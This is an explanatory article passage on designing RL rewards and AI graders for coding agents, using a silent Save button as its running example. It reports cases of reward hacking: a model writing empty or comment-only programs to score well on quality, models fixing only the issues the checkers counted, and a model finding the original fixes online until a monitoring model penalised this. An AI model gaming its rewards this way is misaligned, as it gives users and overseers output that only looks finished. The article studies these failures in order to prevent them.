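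This browser-based grader could easily detect a Save button that does nothing visible if its checklist included that check. The checklists for an earlier, screenshot-based version had about 26 items per page, of which only two or three (9.3%) concerned user experience.

### When the quality score becomes the target

Kadam describes a system called REAL, whose developers found that rewarding code quality alone led the model to write empty programs or nothing but comments. An empty file gets an excellent score because it contains no untidy code. The RL methods in Kadam's review that avoided this problem rewarded working code as well as quality.

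A reward can include polish without ever favouring it over function. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a correct fix 3 points and added smaller rewards for things like writing tests that catch faulty versions of the code. The smaller rewards can differ by at most 2.6 points in total, so every correct fix outscores every incorrect one, and the extras affect only the ranking of equally correct attempts. Under a similar reward for settings pages, a working page without an animation would always outscore a broken page with a lovely one. The weighted sum that Dou and colleagues used could give the broken page the higher score, as long as the site still built and displayed.

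Even then, a model can game the reward among attempts that work. Kadam ran RL on two Gemma 4 models with a reward for code that passed its tests and triggered no warnings from automatic code checkers. To make the comparison fair, Kadam took the best of four samples from each model before and after training.

The trained models' code had about a third fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines, falling from 19.2 to 12.9 for one model and from 20.7 to 14.0 for the other. Other measures barely changed. Neither model's code became measurably simpler. An AI judge's rating on a five-point scale rose by 0.03 for one model and 0.17 for the other, and human ratings rose by 0.07, well within the margin of error of about 0.26. Training mostly fixed the issues the checkers counted, which suggests that rewarding specific details improves those details but doesn't make models more careful in general.

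It is hard to know how typical this is, because only 15 of the 124 training studies in Kadam's review measured any quality besides correctness and the one they targeted. If a reward for tidy code made error messages worse, most of these studies would not have detected it.

Developers can also change the reward as the model finds ways around it. During RL on coding tasks, the Qwen Team used a second model to look for new kinds of cheating, such as finding the original fix online, and added penalties for each one it found. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the share of benchmark issues the model solved by suspicious means fell from 28.57% without this monitoring to 0.56% with it, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This took continual work, and padding a page with unnecessary code is harder to define as cheating than looking up the answer.

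### Expectations that nobody wrote down

Somebody still has to decide what goes on the checklist. The Qwen Team argues that people often can't state their full expectations until they see a result that violates one. A company could write hundreds of expectations into its graders and still leave out one that matters for a particular app.

According to the Qwen Team, a good grader has to be practical to run at scale, close to what people want, and hard to fool. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what people want. AI judges are also easy to run at scale and can check more, but a model in training learns to exploit them. Human experts are reliable but far too slow to grade millions of attempts.

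Adding rules doesn't necessarily make an AI judge better. When the Qwen Team developed instructions for a model that assesses whole codebases, the model picked the best of a small set of attempts 67.4% of the time with the fourth version. That fell to 59.6% with the fifth version, which had many more rules.

When the AI judges for web pages used the checklists, they ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between individual pages. If a tie was a possible verdict, random guessing would have agreed with people about a third of the time. RL relies on comparing attempts at the same task, so a judge that ranks models well may still be bad at picking the better of two similar settings pages.

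Some important qualities are hard to grade. *The Verification Horizon* lists the naturalness of animations, the responsiveness of feedback and overall "polish" among those that current graders assess poorly. An automatic check can confirm that an email card opens where the user clicked, but it is harder to check whether the movement feels right.

A reward may not need to list every detail. People don't learn to be considerate from a complete list either, and a model that got credit for enough different details might learn the general habit of thinking about the person using the page. Surge AI's results mildly support this, since its model improved on kinds of work that weren't in its training tasks, but Kadam's results are evidence against it.

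A fairly simple experiment could help settle whether rewarding some details teaches a model to supply others. Researchers could list 30 details that users expect of web pages and train one copy of a model with a reward that checks for 20 of them, though the requests never mention them. A second copy would train on the same tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. If the first copy also supplied more of the other ten details than the second, the training would have generalized and the checklist could stay short. If it improved only on the 20, companies would have to find and reward each detail separately. The grader would also need to penalize unwanted extras, or the model might learn to add messages and animations everywhere.

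### Learning from users' reactions

Companies could learn the expectations from the people who have them instead of writing the list. The Qwen Team tried this with 125,528 coding sessions between its company's senior engineers and an AI assistant. A model labelled each reply from an engineer as positive, neutral or negative about what the assistant had just done. Excluding the messages that opened a session, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

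The Qwen Team then trained a model to raise the probability of responses that engineers liked and lower the probability of those they rejected, relative to a frozen copy of itself. The training used stored sessions, whereas in ordinary RL the model would make new attempts and get new reactions. The model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 28.1% of an internal benchmark, compared with 54.2% and 14.8% for a model trained to imitate all the sessions. Just leaving the rejected responses out of the imitation data made results worse, so the complaints were useful for more than filtering the data.

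Those benchmarks measure whether the agent finished the task, but users' reactions are most needed for other aspects of its work. An AI judge also rated the agents' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified in six categories, including omissions. On tasks the agents solved, ratings improved in every category, but by only 0.5% to 6.8%. Ratings improved more on tasks they failed, where the trained agent wasted less effort and explained problems more clearly.

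Reactions like these may also fail to reflect small details. The Qwen Team's labelling scheme counts it as implicit approval when an engineer accepts a result and moves straight on to a new request. If the engineer never pressed the Save button, or found its lack of response too minor to mention, training would treat the button as a success. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about errors in carrying out the work and 21.1% were about misunderstandings.

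The engineers were also reacting as programmers, while a silent button most bothers the people who use the finished app. These users rarely talk to the coding agent, but their behaviour can still reveal the problem. If the app recorded that people often press Save twice and then reload the page, a company could take that as a sign that the page needs a confirmation message, even if nobody had thought to put one on a checklist.
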